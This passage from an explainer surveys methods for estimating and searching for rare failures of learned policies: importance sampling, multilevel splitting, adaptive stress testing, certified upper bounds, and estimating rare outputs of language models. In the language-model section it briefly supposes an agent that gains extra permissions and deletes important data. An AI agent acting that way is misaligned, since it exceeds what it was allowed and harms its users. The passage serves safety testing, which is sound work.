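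The predictor does not have to get the overall failure rate right. If its values are all 100 times too high, it still selects starts in the same proportions, and the estimates stay the same. This helps because weaker policies fail more often than the final one. However, the method assumes that the weaker and final policies fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like those of earlier policies. For example, a late version of a walking policy may fall only at speeds that no early version reached.

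The savings in estimation, about 14 times for driving and 34 times for the humanoid, are much smaller than in search, because an estimate has to cover every common type of failure while a search can stop at the first failure. The estimates still helped the team choose between policies. When the team compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved during training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Importance sampling led the team to choose a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not a safe choice.

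Uesato and colleagues selected only the starting condition, but a later event may cause the failure, such as a surge that arrives just after a server restarts. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) select disturbances during the episode, with probabilities that depend on the current state. They report more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier importance sampling methods on four simulated systems.

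### Dividing a rare failure into stages

*Multilevel splitting* estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a score that rises as an episode gets closer to failure. Suppose the server policy fails if the backlog reaches 6,000 requests in a day, and the tester sets levels at 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 6,000. If one day in ten reaches the first level, and a tenth of the days that reach each level go on to reach the next, the probability of failure is

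0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

The tester starts with 1,000 simulated days. About 100 of them reach a backlog of 1,000, and the simulator saves its complete state when each one does. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from these saved states with fresh random traffic, counts how many reach 2,000, and continues in the same way. The six stages take 6,000 runs. If the runs within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million simulated days to match that precision. The real error is larger because runs that share a saved state are not independent.

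*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a related version for systems whose inputs can all be chosen at the start. The tester makes random changes to the inputs that reached the last level, instead of restarting the simulator partway through.

Testers rarely know in advance where to set the levels. The adaptive version in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) discards a fixed share of the runs at each stage, say the 90 percent furthest from failure, and sets the next level at the boundary between the discarded runs and the rest. It does not need a model of where failures lie, which can help it find several different kinds of failure.

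The score still determines which runs survive. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) points out that splitting can fail when the danger depends on a rare combination of timings that the score leaves out. Suppose a service fails only if its second power supply breaks while the repair of the first has more than an hour left. A score that counts broken power supplies treats a repair with five minutes left the same as one with five hours left. The paper's method works backwards from the failure to find which timer values can still lead to it, then includes these in the score.

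### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* treats the environment as an opponent that learns. At each step, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements, and the policy responds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator returns the probability of these disturbances and whether a failure has occurred. The algorithm uses this information to look for the most likely sequence that makes the policy fail. A common form of its total reward is

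the sum of log(probability of each disturbance) − (0 if the policy failed, otherwise K + βd),

where K is a fixed penalty for ending without a failure, d measures how far the episode was from one, and β is a weight. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so between two sequences that cause a failure, the likelier one earns more.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the system's developers. They also searched for differences between ACAS X and TCAS, the existing system. The results increased their confidence in ACAS X and contributed to its certification. Testers could use a similar comparison to look for conditions where a learned policy fails and its fallback does not.

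In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) also rewards the search for finding severe failures, which could help an operator who worries more about very large losses than about common small ones.

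The most likely failure sequence may be far less probable than failure overall. For example, it might have a probability of one in 10 million, while a million other failure sequences each have a probability of one in a billion. The total probability of failure is then about one in 1,000, and ruling out the most likely sequence would hardly change it.

Other methods search for the worst environment, regardless of how likely it is. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, studied agents that had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze. Agents of this kind had reached human-level average performance on randomly generated mazes. By repeatedly changing the layout, the researchers found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents also failed in these mazes, including some with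 quite different network architectures. This suggests that one agent's failures can guide the search for another's, as Uesato and colleagues assume, but the result does not show how often random mazes would cause such failures.

### Accumulated switching as a guide

A search for failures caused by thrashing needs a score that rises before the loss becomes large. One candidate is the amount of switching so far in the episode, such as the number of reversals or cancelled server start-ups. If a day counts as a failure once the policy cancels 60 start-ups, a tester could use splitting with levels at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 cancellations. The count never falls, so every failed run passes through all the levels in order.

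Stress testing can use the same count. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional reward term that distinguishes between episodes that don't end in failure. If this term is based on how many more cancellations are needed to reach 60, the search algorithm gets a higher reward for a day with 45 cancellations than for one with five, even though neither is a failure.

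A good score must also include the time left. A day with 40 cancellations by noon is much more likely to reach 60 than a day with 40 cancellations by 11 p.m. From a first batch of runs, the tester can estimate the chance of failure for each combination of count and time, then use that estimate as the score.

If the failure is instead a large backlog, switching is a useful score only when it tends to precede the backlog. Suppose half of these failures follow heavy switching, and in the other half the policy confidently holds too few servers. Splitting on cancellations alone would miss the second half, since those runs never reach the first level. The tester can correct the estimate by letting runs that miss a level continue to the end of the day and counting their failures too, but this finds confident errors no more efficiently than plain sampling. A score that combines cancellations with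 the backlog would guide the search toward both kinds of failure. The published searches described above mostly measure distance from failure in other ways, so testers would have to check how well switching works on a failure whose rate they already know.

### Certifying an upper limit

Importance sampling gives an estimate, but an operator may need an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. A few huge weights can make such a limit impossible to calculate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid this by mixing two kinds of test. A share α of the tests comes from a region where failures seem likely, and the rest come from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed

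W = 1 / (1 − α),

because every condition appears at least 1 − α times as often as in plain sampling. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

m + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where N is the number of tests, m is the weighted failure rate, and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes.

Dietrich and colleagues first applied this to a car that has to brake without hitting the car ahead. They calculated which starting conditions would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. They then simulated a car that braked at only 3, and it crashed from about 0.85 percent of those conditions. Most of the failures lay near the edge of the set, in a small region that random tests seldom reached. As the number of tests grew, the new limit approached the true failure rate faster than the standard limit from plain sampling.

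In the second test, a simulated drone had to keep within a range of heights. After a million runs, the new method gave an upper bound of 1.38 percent on the failure rate, and the standard method gave one of 1.43 percent. The true rate was about 1.37 percent. The region that the researchers had identified as dangerous did not include all the failures, but the ordinary tests in the mixture covered the rest.

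Both failure rates were around 1 percent, and the method helps much less with very rare failures. If no test fails, m and V are zero, and with α = 0.5 and 95 percent confidence the limit is about 17/N, nearly six times the 3/N that plain sampling gives. Certifying a rate below one in a million would take at least 17 million tests, no matter how well they cover the dangerous region.

### Estimating rare outputs of a language model

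A language model can produce a rare failure even on a fixed prompt, because it draws each token at random. The method of Angell and colleagues mentioned earlier estimated probabilities near 1 in 10,000, but it needs examples of the unwanted output to build its sampling distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that works without such examples.

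They make a copy of the model and change its weights so that it produces the rare event more often. They then sample from the copy and correct for the change. If the original model gives token y_t the probability p_t and the copy gives it q_t, the importance weight of a whole text is

(p_1/q_1) × (p_2/q_2) × … × (p_L/q_L).

Small changes compound over a long text. If p_t/q_t were 1.2 at every step, the weight after 50 tokens would be about 9,100. The copy therefore has to produce the event often while otherwise staying close to the original model.

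Training the copy maximises the average of

S − λR.

S is a *surrogate* score that rises as the event becomes more likely. R is the sum, over all tokens, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the copy's and the original's next-token probabilities. The weight λ increases when a few texts dominate the estimate and decreases when the texts' importance weights are nearly equal.

The surrogate is needed because the copy may at first produce no examples of the event. If the event is the appearance of a certain word, S can be the log-probability of that word averaged over all positions, which is informative even when the word never appears. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important data, S could measure the probability of the delete command alone. This choice would also favour texts that are not failures, but those texts only waste samples. A surrogate that ignores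 one way of failing is worse, because the copy may then almost never fail in that way.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two models. Most of the events were the appearance of a single chosen token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, and some had probabilities as low as one in a billion. The team could check such low probabilities because the original model outputs the exact probability of every possible next token, so even a text without the chosen token helps to estimate how likely that token was to appear.

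For single-token events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used to train the copy. For 50-token texts, getting 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples after training, compared with 92 million for plain sampling.

The remaining error was large. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in 10 million was about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. If the estimate was 10 failures in a billion runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from fewer than one to about 160. That precision may be enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to compare two similar models.

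The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest gain was 11-fold after counting the compute used for training, and plain sampling took less compute for four of the five events tested. The two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion, are far smaller than those that now run agents. The tests also used short texts rather than long sequences of tool calls, so they do not show how the method would perform on an agent that can delete files.

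### How a search can give false reassurance

An importance sampling estimate can be correct on average but wrong in nearly every run. Suppose a policy's failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and half the failures come from a region that the sampler almost never selects. The sampler produces a failure there only once in a million tests on average, and that failure has a weight of 5. If the tester runs 10,000 tests and measures the other half of the failures exactly, the estimate will be half the true rate 99 percent of the time and about 50 times too high the other 1 percent. Repeating all 10,000 tests a few times would probably give the same low estimate each time.

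*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) found a similar problem when estimating how often a simulated self-driving system broke traffic rules. Plain sampling produced no violations of the rarer rules, so it estimated their probability as zero. Adaptive importance sampling produced more violations of one rule as it learned, but its estimate of the probability of a violation fell, probably because it concentrated on a few unlikely ways to break the rule. Splitting gave the most accurate estimates for all the rules, judged against 100,000 ordinary simulations.

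The weights do not always reveal such a gap. Suppose a language model can produce a harmful text in two ways, one with probability 1 in a billion and the other with probability 99 in a billion. If the modified copy uses the first way in half its outputs and never uses the second, all the harmful samples may have nearly equal weights. The estimate then looks stable but is 100 times too low. Yang and colleagues warn that their measure of weight stability cannot rule this out. Keeping some ordinary samples in the mixture, as Dietrich and colleagues do, limits the weights, but a small test may still contain no failures produced the second way.

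A search also cannot find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. For example, a test that replays recorded traffic cannot produce a retry loop. Conversely, a search algorithm may exploit a flaw in the simulator and report failures that could not happen in reality. Developers can try to reproduce some of the reported failures on the real system, or in a more detailed simulator, before changing the policy. This helps remove false alarms but does not reveal failures missing from the first simulator.

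Every search depends on how failure is defined. In the humanoid test by Uesato and colleagues, a policy succeeds if it never falls, even if it shakes constantly. If the company in the server example defined failure as a backlog above 5,000 requests, a policy that cancels 30 start-ups an hour could pass every test. Such a policy could also pass a short test if each reversal wastes little and the total waste only becomes serious after several days.

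To catch slow thrashing, the tester can define failure by the total cost of an episode that lasts as long as a typical deployment, or by the cost of start-ups that handled no requests. A simpler definition would set a limit on the number of switches, but the tester would then have to hold actions for longer, as described earlier, to distinguish thrashing from useful scaling.
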